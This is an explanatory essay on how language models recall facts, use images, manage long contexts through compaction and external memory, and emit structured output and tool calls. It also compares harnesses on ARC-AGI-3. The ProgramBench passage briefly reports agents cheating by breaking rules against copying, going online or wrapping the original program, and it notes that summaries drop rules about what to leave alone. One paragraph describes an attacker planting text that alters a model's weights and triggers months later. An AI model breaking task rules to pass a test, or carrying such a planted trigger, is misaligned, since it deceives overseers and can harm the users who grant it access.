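Training can improve recall without changing the interface. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions, rewarding only correct answers. Its score on new questions from the same collection rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its score also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that it had not trained on.

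After training, the model's reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and it often reached the right answer earlier. The gains on other question sets were smaller, so part of the large gain on trivia may come from learning the conventions of that question set. Still, the model recalled more facts with the same vocabulary and about the same amount of text.

The token loop is partly a way to retrieve facts. The text a model generates becomes part of its input, which helps it retrieve knowledge that the question alone did not bring up. A system without these written steps would need another way to retrieve that knowledge.

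### Details of an image

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which a language model processes together with the text tokens. Unlike a stored fact, a visual detail is in the input, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it from its weights. Even so, a detail that the encoder captures can be missing from the answer.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs of images, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. They asked questions such as how many legs the animal had. The model gave the right number for 138 of 197 ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, its answer did not change after the edit.

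The researchers trained a probe for each layer to predict a number from 1 to 9 using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Among the edited images for which the model had given the familiar number, a probe in a middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure was 62.5%. In later layers, the familiar number became more probable than the true one.

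These percentages may be somewhat too high, since only one of several layers had to pass the threshold. The probes were also small neural networks, which can do more computation of their own than a linear probe. However, Zhou and colleagues counted only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on examples it had not seen in training. Unlike the *Inside-Out* probe, these probes read the state before anyone supplied an answer, so the results are better evidence that the information was available when the model needed it.

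The researchers tested whether the model used this information by running it on the ordinary image and replacing the last token's hidden state with the one from the edited image, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this barely changed the output scores. Most of the effect appeared around layer 27 of 36, where attention brought in information from other positions. The number the probe could read in the middle layers seems to have been a copy the model hardly used.

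Even the full effect of the edit was small. Replacing the state in the last layer shifted the scores toward the true number by an average of 0.301. This multiplies the odds of the true number relative to the familiar one by e^0.301, or about 1.35, which is far too little to change the answer if the model scores two legs much higher.

The detail therefore reached a hidden state but did not affect the output. The vocabulary wasn't the obstacle, since a model can write "3" as easily as "2". A wider output layer probably wouldn't help either, because the later hidden states already favor the familiar number. Fine-tuning on such pairs did help, raising the smaller model's accuracy on the cases studied from 11.6% to 65.2%.

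Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, found a similar mismatch in six vision-language models by blurring the part of each image that the question was about. Depending on the model and benchmark, the blurring left the next-token probabilities almost unchanged for 40–97% of the questions. Zhang then took 83 such questions and trained linear probes on each model's image encoder. The probes distinguished blurred images from clear ones with 72–79% accuracy, but the model's most likely token changed in only 2–11% of cases.

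This is weaker evidence that models don't use the visual information they represent. Guessing would give the probes 50%, and detecting that part of a picture is blurred is different from identifying what the picture shows. The 83 questions were also ones where one of the models had barely reacted to the blur, so low rates of change are unsurprising. And the probes read the image encoder, so the information may never have reached the language model's hidden states. An unchanged answer can also be correct. On one test of whether objects appear in a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B had an error rate of only 10.5% on the fifth of questions where it reacted least to the blur.

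Benchmarks can therefore reward answers that depend little on the image. Zhou and colleagues blurred whole images in steps until no outlines were recognizable. On RePOPE, another test of whether objects are present, about half of the answers stayed the same at every step, and over 90% of those were correct. A model can often guess from the question what a picture is likely to contain.

In other cases, a model never forms the visual information. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, gave models short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, and asked how many of each the picture would contain. The vision-language models did well when they saw the picture, but when they saw only the program, they did no better than the text-only models they were based on, even when they could reason in writing. Probes also found no more visual structure in their hidden states than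 in those of the text-only models, so a better output channel would not have helped. Singh and colleagues got better results by training a model to produce, from the program alone, the hidden states it would have had with the picture.

Visual errors are still common in much stronger models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated attempts and on four versions of each question.

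Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. Writing can help a model recall a fact from its weights, but it seems a poor way to recover a detail the model missed in a picture. Extra reasoning would probably help more if the missing detail were usually present in the hidden states and only needed more time to reach the output.

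But the exam grades only answers, so it can't show whether a detail got lost in the image encoder or in the language model. The share of visual errors also depends on the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, which favors subjects where models were already weak. *HumanSightBench* (2026) supports the general finding with a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. Current models show consistent weaknesses on them.

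## The context window and weights that do not change

In the experiments on hidden knowledge, every fact was in the weights and every visual detail was in the prompt. A model in use also needs information that is in neither, such as an instruction from yesterday's conversation or a mistake it made an hour ago. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) gives the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's model as May 18, 2026, six months before its release, and notes that users can't fine-tune it. Any information about later events therefore has to reach the model as tokens.

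With frozen weights θ, the probabilities of the next token depend only on θ and the tokens in the context window:

p(next token) = f(θ, x₁, …, xₙ), where n is at most the window size

If two conversations differ only in text that has left the window, the model gives exactly the same probabilities in both. A file or database entry has no effect until the harness puts its contents back into the window. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news publication Transformer, explains that Claude's apparent memory of a user works this way. Software stores information from earlier chats in a separate database, which the model consults like an attached file.

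### What a longer window costs

Attention makes long windows expensive. For every token, each attention head uses three short lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d), output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of each list, often 128. Reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons per head, which is 20 billion for 200,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) states that doubling the context takes four times the resources. That is true of the comparisons, but the rest of the network's computation only doubles.

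The key-value cache also grows in proportion to the text. Take a model with 60 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Each token has a key and a value, so it adds:

60 · 8 · 128 · 2 · 2 = 245,760 bytes

For a single conversation, the cache takes up about 49 gigabytes at 200,000 tokens and about 246 gigabytes at a million. With standard attention, the hardware has to read the whole cache to produce each new token. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026) found that the running times of two older open models rose non-linearly as context grew to 15,000 words, with moving data from memory becoming the limiting factor.

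Prices reflect some of this. TrustList gives GPT-6.2 Astra's input price as $8 per million tokens, which doubles for the whole request if it exceeds 272,000 tokens. Input therefore costs $2.18 for a request of 272,000 tokens and $4.37 for one that is 1,000 tokens longer.

Leading models now have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's holds 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists 1 million for that model. Gemini 4 Argon has 1,048,576 for input, reasoning and output together, according to a Chinese news report, 杨's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (2026). Older models also had windows this large. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists about a million for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are several generations older, and Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold roughly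 2 million.

A chat product may offer a shorter context window than the model behind it. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, June 2026) reported complaints from only a couple of users that Gemini chats lost earlier text well before the advertised million tokens.

### Accuracy falls before the window is full

A text can fit into the window and still be hard for the model to use. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, with contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median drop in score at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. The largest Llama 3.1 model dropped 26.5 points, and one model did not drop at all. Many models also made up more answers about things that did not appear in the documents. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of made-up answers to such questions rose from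 41.7% to 53.9%.

The decline can also be sudden. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found that open Qwen models performed about as well on longer texts as on shorter ones, up to a certain length. Beyond that length, their F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from about 0.55 to 0.3. The paper attributes this to such models adapting mainly to short and medium texts.

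The attention formula suggests another possible cause. Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token competes for a share. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than all the others, which score the same. Its weight is:

a = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

This comes to 96% with 1,000 tokens, 10% with 200,000 and 2% with a million. Real models have many heads and can learn to produce larger score differences, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't predict its size in practice.

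Most of the models in these tests are open models well behind the current leaders, and results vary a lot between models. *FronTalk* (2026) found GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro fairly robust in long conversations about web pages, while Claude 4 Sonnet improved with a smaller window, even one of only 10,000 tokens. In *CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn new material from their context, all models got worse as the context grew. Extra reasoning helped more of the models at longer lengths, so some of the lost accuracy was recoverable without changing the window.

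An input's length alone is a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, point out that frontier models can reliably find a single phrase in more than a million tokens. But GPT-5 scored only 44.0% on OOLONG, a test with 131,000 tokens of input in which almost every line affects the answer. On a version that requires comparing pairs of entries, it scored 0.1% with an input of 32,000 tokens, far less than the 272,000 it can accept.

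### Compaction

When an agent's context gets too long, the harness usually has the model summarize it and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. Suppose a programming agent has used 200,000 tokens. The user began by asking it to speed up a shop's website without touching the folder that holds the payment code. Compaction then takes three steps:

1. The harness notices that the token count has reached its threshold and asks the model to summarize its work.
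2. The model writes 2,000 tokens about the goal, the files it has changed, the two tests that still fail and what it plans to do next.
3. The harness discards the old context and starts a new one with the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

In this example, the summary leaves out the rule about the payment folder. The agent can reread any file, but it has no other copy of the rule.

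At 17.6 bits per token, the summary carries at most about 35,000 bits, or 4.4 kilobytes. The model in the calculation above would have held 49 gigabytes of internal results, about 11 million times as much. However, it computed all of those results from 200,000 tokens, which carry at most 3.5 million bits, or 440 kilobytes. A factor of about 112,000 therefore comes from computation that the model could repeat if it had the original text. The remaining factor of 100 comes from the difference in size between the text and the summary, and compaction can permanently lose the information that the summary leaves out.

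Most of the text in the context window may not matter. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* reports that search results made up 96.7% of a web-search agent's context by the fourth step. In one example, all the agent needed from a long page about a motor race was the name of the driver, Sébastien Buemi, so that it could look up his year of birth next.

The difficulty is knowing in advance which parts will matter. There are far more possible histories than possible summaries, so some different histories, H₁ and H₂, must end up with the same one:

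C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

*KVMem* (2026) uses this to show that no lossy summary is guaranteed to keep what later steps will need. If a question depends on a difference between H₁ and H₂, the summary can't supply the answer. Summaries are especially likely to lose exact values. In an example from *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a summary keeps the statement that the drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes but drops the measurements of how strongly it affects each one.

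*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticizes both usual rules for when to compact the context. Waiting until the window is nearly full leaves the model working with outdated text for a long time, and compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a task. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model summarizing 96,000 tokens has the same trouble with long text as it does in other tasks, and writes short, inconsistent summaries.

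Even so, compaction often does little harm to benchmark scores. Salle and colleagues ran agents with compaction thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce AI research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same at every threshold, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The agents' work was on disk, so they could recover most of what a summary left out.

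Summaries preserved rules less well. In ProgramBench, agents must rebuild an existing program without copying it, going online or wrapping the original. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth dropped 1.93, even though the harness's instructions explicitly called for lasting constraints. The average number of rules dropped per summary was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

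Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to later summaries building on earlier ones, so that a lost rule stays lost. That is surely part of the cause, but the number of compactions also differed between models, so the later averages may contain more runs from the models that drop the most rules. The rate of loss also wasn't constant. If every compaction had removed 31% of the remaining rules, as the first did, about 3% would have survived ten rounds, but 36% did.

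The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The study did not measure whether the agents later broke the missing rules. In the ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't explain why it started.

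### Notes and files

An agent can also keep information in files outside the window. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes two such systems. ACE builds a written playbook for a type of task from feedback on earlier attempts, and ACM trains agents to edit their own context and retrieve discarded text. Neither loses what it has stored, but the agent still has to look for the right passage at the right time.

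An agent can fail to benefit from its saved history even when that history is complete. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This did not improve any model's results beyond the margin of error, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The fall may be partly chance, because there were only two runs on each of three papers. The lack of improvement resembles the models' failures to recall facts from their weights.

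### Recursive calls over a long input

Zhang and colleagues keep the input outside the window from the beginning. Their Recursive Language Model (RLM) works as follows:

1. Software stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. It tells the model only the length, the first few words and how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code that searches the text or cuts it into pieces.
3. The code can call a language model on any piece, including inside a loop, and store the answers in further variables.
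4. The main model sees only a shortened version of what the code prints. When the code fills a variable reserved for the final answer, the software returns its contents.

A few lines of code can therefore start thousands of calls, each with a nearly empty window. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal version in which the model starts and ends such calls with reserved tokens.

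The table shows GPT-5's scores in percent. The questions in BrowseComp-Plus are about a collection of 1,000 documents, only a few of which are relevant. Calls within the RLM used the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input in the window | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated compaction | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
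| Coding agent, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without further calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

When only a few passages matter, searching is enough. On the document questions, an ordinary coding agent with access to a file did as well as the RLM. The compaction agent did worse, perhaps partly because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote its summaries.

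The result on pairs is more surprising because the input takes up only an eighth of GPT-5's window. A thousand entries form 499,500 pairs, far too many to go through in writing, but a program can easily do so once a model has labeled each entry. One level of calls raised the score from 0.1% to 58.0% and the average cost from $0.16 to $0.33. GPT-5's weights stayed the same, so this is one of the largest known gains from changing only how a model receives and works on its input. It doesn't show that GPT-5 had been representing the answer all along, because much of the gain came from using code. GPT-5 scored 43.9% with code but no further calls.

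RLMs can also make a model worse. On a test of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2's mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and rose to 32.0% only with hints on how to divide up the problems, although its overall score rose from 38.7% to 50.6% and its chess score from 36.6% to 93.0%. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG dropped from 48.0% to 26.0% with a second level of calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's trouble with deeper recursion to frequent syntax errors in its code.

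### Replacing tool results with vectors

Summaries, notes and recursive calls return their results as text. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, from November 2026, instead turns each search result into 128 vectors that take the place of token embeddings in the agent's input. A small language model reads the task, the agent's current reasoning and the search result, and an adapter converts its hidden states into vectors the agent can use. Images of text, as in DeepSeek-OCR, save space in a similar way.

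The agent's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts the compressor so that the agent's next action is as similar as possible with the vectors and with the full text:

loss = λ₁ · KL(p_full ‖ p_latent) + λ₂ · CE(y, p_latent)

KL measures how far apart the two probability distributions are, CE penalizes a low probability for the recorded action y, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. The compressor doesn't need to preserve information that has no effect on the next action.

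The method cut token use by 70–89% and running time by 24–56% across four sets of questions and two pairs of models. Accuracy was higher than with the full text in all eight combinations. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 11.0% to 25.7% for a Qwen agent on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, and from 21.5% to 23.5% for a GLM agent on Natural Questions. With only eight vectors per result, the GLM agent had an F1 of 26.3% on Natural Questions, about the same as its 26.1% with the full text. These agents evidently did not need most of the text in the window.

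The results are weaker evidence on whether vectors are better than words. Text summaries alone raised the Qwen agent's score on HotpotQA to 23.1%, most of the way to 25.7%. On Natural Questions, a compressor with the same architecture, trained to reconstruct the text rather than preserve the agent's actions, scored only 17.0%. The training goal clearly made a large difference, and the comparison did not include a text summarizer trained towards the same goal. A compressor that preserves only the next action might also discard details that matter ten steps later, which is the problem *KVMem* describes.

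### Changing the weights during use

None of these methods changes the model's weights. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, Goedecke argues that changing the weights during use is technically easy, because developers could keep training the model on new conversations. The hard part is making the model better instead of worse without people supervising the process. Training on new material can overwrite what the network knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

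One way to limit the damage is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds a small trainable correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together have 262,144. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would not turn the book into a motorcycle manual. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (2026) replaces the usual training run with a second network that reads a document and produces the correction.

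Google's Titans architecture has a memory module that changes its own weights as it reads, while the core model stays frozen. In simplified form, the module M learns to return the value v when it receives the key k:

M ← M − η ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient ∇ shows how to change the module's weights to reduce the error, and η sets the size of the step. Surprising input produces a large error and therefore a large change. The full rule also lets old content fade. Unlike a key-value cache, the module stays the same size however much input it processes.

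A later Google design, Nested Learning, updates some parts of a network quickly and others slowly. In one experiment, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model learning only from its context lost much of its ability in the first language when it learned the second. A version with memory that updates at three speeds did nearly as well as when it learned one language alone.

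Nested Learning is promising, but the models built from scratch on it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such models probably just forget "a little bit less". They still depend on people to prepare their training data, and the tests did not show them picking up new skills in realistic settings.

Goedecke raises two practical objections to updating a model's weights during use that better algorithms wouldn't remove. An attacker could plant text that changes the weights and takes effect months later, when the model has access to something valuable. A company that upgrades to a new model may also lose what the old one learned about it, because that knowledge is stored in the old model's weights. Written notes can move to any new model, and people can read and correct them.

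### Can text memory replace learning?

Researchers disagree about how much frozen weights matter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed it was a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Transformer, which collects these views, also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks models could transform the world without continual learning.

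Part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning. Text is a good way to carry forward information such as a customer's address or the reason a test failed, but skills are harder to write down. No prompt could turn GPT-2 into a current model, however long its window, and a program that gets better at a game over a million rounds does so by changing its weights rather than by keeping written notes. As a small example, Liao and Shi found that further training helped Llama with rhymes more reliably than seeing the letters did.

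However, changing the weights often fails to teach a model what people want it to learn. Goedecke writes that fine-tuning a model on a company's code does not reliably teach it to understand that code, and he doubts that an automatic process would do better than a deliberate one. An agent that reads the relevant files can start working right away. Modern models also learned many general skills during training, so they may need only a short note about which ones to apply.

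Text memory therefore looks sufficient for many jobs that require new facts but only familiar skills. It is much less clear that it would be enough to learn what a person learns in their first ten years in a profession, or to learn a new field of science unlike anything in the training data. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same long experience, let one keep notes and update the other's weights, and then give both unfamiliar problems. The language experiment comes closest to this, but it covered only two languages and one small model.

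### How the two limits interact

The context window and the frozen weights are separate limits. A model that learned continuously would still have trouble with a new input that requires half a million comparisons, because it has to process the input before learning from it. An unlimited window would let a model keep every word, but the model would still have only the skills from its training.

Each limit makes the other worse. Because the weights don't change, an agent has to keep everything it learns on the job in the window. With 100,000 tokens of notes about a company, the model from the earlier example would need 25 gigabytes of cache before it started on a task, and its accuracy might already be lower. It would need the same notes for every later task. Because the window is finite, the harness eventually has to shorten the notes or leave some out, and the weights contain no other copy.

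The rule about the payment folder was lost because the context window was limited and the model's weights did not change. An unlimited window would have kept the rule in the context, and a model that had learned the rule in its weights could have followed it without the text.

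## Output formats, tools and routes other than text

The harness decides what a model gets to remember, and it also decides what happens to the model's output. Many programs can use that output only in a fixed format. The most common one is JSON, which gives every value a label. A travel website might need a suggestion in this form:

`{"city": "Boston", "nights": 3}`

If the model writes "Sure!" first or leaves out a quotation mark, the program can't read the answer.

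### How software enforces a format

Constrained decoding rules out such errors. At every step, software checks the vocabulary against a grammar, which is a formal description of the text it will accept, and sets the probability of every forbidden token to 0. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

p_C(v) = p(v) / Z if token v is allowed, and 0 if it isn't

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose a model would begin its answer with "Sure" 50% of the time, with an opening brace 40% of the time and with "The" 10% of the time. If the grammar allows only the brace, Z is 0.4 and the brace's probability rises to 100%, with no change to the model's weights.

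This method looks only one token ahead, which can distort the answer. Suppose the website offers hotels only in Boston and New York, and the grammar allows no other city. Without the grammar, the model would suggest New Orleans 60% of the time, Boston 30% and New York 10%. "New" therefore has a probability of 70% as the first token, and the software allows it because "New York" begins that way. After "New", it allows only "York". The website therefore suggests New York 70% of the time, although the model gives Boston three times the probability of New York.

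*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that try to correct this. They aim for the model's own distribution over whole answers, restricted to the valid ones, which would give Boston 75% and New York 25%. Nobody can calculate that distribution exactly for long outputs, so practical methods approximate it by drawing many samples.

### Does a strict format make models reason worse?

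In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned considerably worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML. Stricter format rules caused larger losses, according to the summary in *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied that the study had compared constrained and unconstrained models unfairly.

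The disagreement is partly about whether accuracy falls because the prompt asks for a format such as JSON or because constrained decoding then limits which tokens the model can pick. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by giving models the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. They used science questions, competition mathematics and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The table shows average accuracy for free answers and the change in percentage points for formatted ones.

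| Model | Free answer | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
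| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six open models at the top of the table, requesting a format caused most of the loss. In a direct comparison with identical prompts, the request lowered their scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues conclude that the loss occurs "at the prompt—not the decoder", which is a little too strong, since enforcement still caused more than a quarter of it. In GPT-5.4 nano, enforcement caused nearly all of the loss. On mathematics, requesting XML lowered that model's accuracy by 2.7 points, but enforcing XML lowered it by 59.4.

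Just asking a model for structured output can make its answers worse, because it has to solve the problem and produce valid structure in the same text. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this is hardest for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. They need to write down partial results, but a rigid format forces them to do so in fields that a programmer designed for other purposes. The program then receives a wrong answer in a valid format, which is harder to notice than broken JSON.

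The model recovers most of the loss if it answers freely and converts its answer afterwards. When Qwen3-32B wrote essays and other texts directly in LaTeX, a language used to typeset documents, its quality score fell 6.8 points from 56.7. The score fell only 0.5 points when the model wrote ordinary prose first and converted it in a second call. The score for direct LaTeX stayed low even when the judge saw the text without its markup, so the writing itself had got worse.

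Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend enforcement with a proof. If the correct answer y* satisfies the grammar, its probability under enforcement is:

p_C(y*) = p(y*) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so enforcement can't make the correct answer less likely. In the hotel example, New York rises from 10% to 70% and Boston stays at 30%. But the proof counts a correct answer in the wrong format as a mistake. It also takes the prompt and the model's reasoning as given, so it doesn't cover a format that interferes with the reasoning. And under the proof, Boston can stay at 30% even when a better method would have raised it to 75%.

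In one experiment, models had to join the last letters of four names, and a second model then extracted the answer from the written reasoning. Requiring the extracted answer to be exactly four letters raised accuracy for all six models, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. This requirement is a fair use of information from the question, but it helps partly by ruling out answers that are wrong for reasons other than format.

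When the models reasoned inside a JSON field instead, the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Across three versions of the prompt, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 71.6% with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 86.9% and 2.6 points when it reasoned freely. But Qwen3-8B did better inside JSON, so a study that tests one prompt per format could find that JSON helps or that it hurts. *Capacity, Not Format* cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

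Format rules hold back some models with fixed weights, but usually by only a few points, and the models can avoid most of the loss by writing more text first. The newer commercial models in Lee and colleagues' tests had no such loss unless the software enforced an unusual format. Those models were small and released in 2025 or soon after, so the current leading models are unlikely to have much trouble with JSON. But if the grammar accepts only a final number, the model has to do all its computation without writing out any steps, unless the harness lets it reason before enforcement begins.

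### From a tool call to an action

A tool call is formatted output that the harness treats as an instruction. If the travel website lets a model book rooms, the process might have four steps:

1. The harness adds a description of each tool to the context, including its name, what it does and which arguments it takes.
2. The model writes `{"tool": "reserve_room", "city": "Boston", "nights": 3}`.
3. The harness reads the text, checks whether the model has permission to book, and runs an ordinary function that contacts the hotel.
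4. The harness adds the hotel's reply to the context as tokens, and the model continues.

The model's part ends when it writes the text in the second step. If the harness has no function for canceling a booking, nothing will happen even if the model writes a flawless cancellation. Once the developers add one, the model can cancel bookings without any change to its weights. A tool that runs code adds far more, because it lets the model do anything that a program on that computer is allowed to do.

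Developers often change the model and the harness at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous product, but this figure reflects both a more efficient model and an updated harness for operating a computer.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, allows a cleaner comparison. It tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks. A model plays simple turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. It receives each frame as text and picks an action, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Human players have the same actions as buttons, and by default models can't run code.

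Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another in November 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detailed account of how the two harnesses differ. It covers the version of the model released in September, which scored 99.9% with the first harness and 62.7% with the second.

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember, and neither gives it a code interpreter or extra moves. The standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

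OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

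OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed a larger gap. The table gives the model's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

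Extra computation can't explain the difference. On games that the model solved with both harnesses, across all settings, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were 3.66 times as fast.

In the last row, the gap was still more than 60 points with reasoning switched off, when the model should have had little private reasoning to retain. Compaction and better access to the game's history may therefore matter at least as much as retained reasoning. ARC Prize didn't test the two features separately. The standard score was also higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the notes, which the standard harness keeps.

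The adapter doesn't clearly replace text with anything else, so this gap may not be evidence about text as a medium. ARC Prize can't see the preserved reasoning and so calls it "opaque". OpenAI describes the retained material as private reasoning messages in the conversation history, and compaction as a summary. The model seems to do better mainly because it can still read what it wrote earlier. It also helps that OpenAI trains its models to work with their past reasoning in view.

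Astra's notes in the games show how much a model can fit into tokens. It invented a compact notation in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" meant an ordered plan for moving parts of a mechanism. Other notes matched each control to its coordinates or recorded the player's position and the direction it was facing.

Changing the harness also changes which model looks best:

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
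|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores come from Faisal. The 97.7% score for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that omits the harness. The list's Gemini score matches the one Faisal gives for the adapter, so the Fable score is probably an adapter score too.

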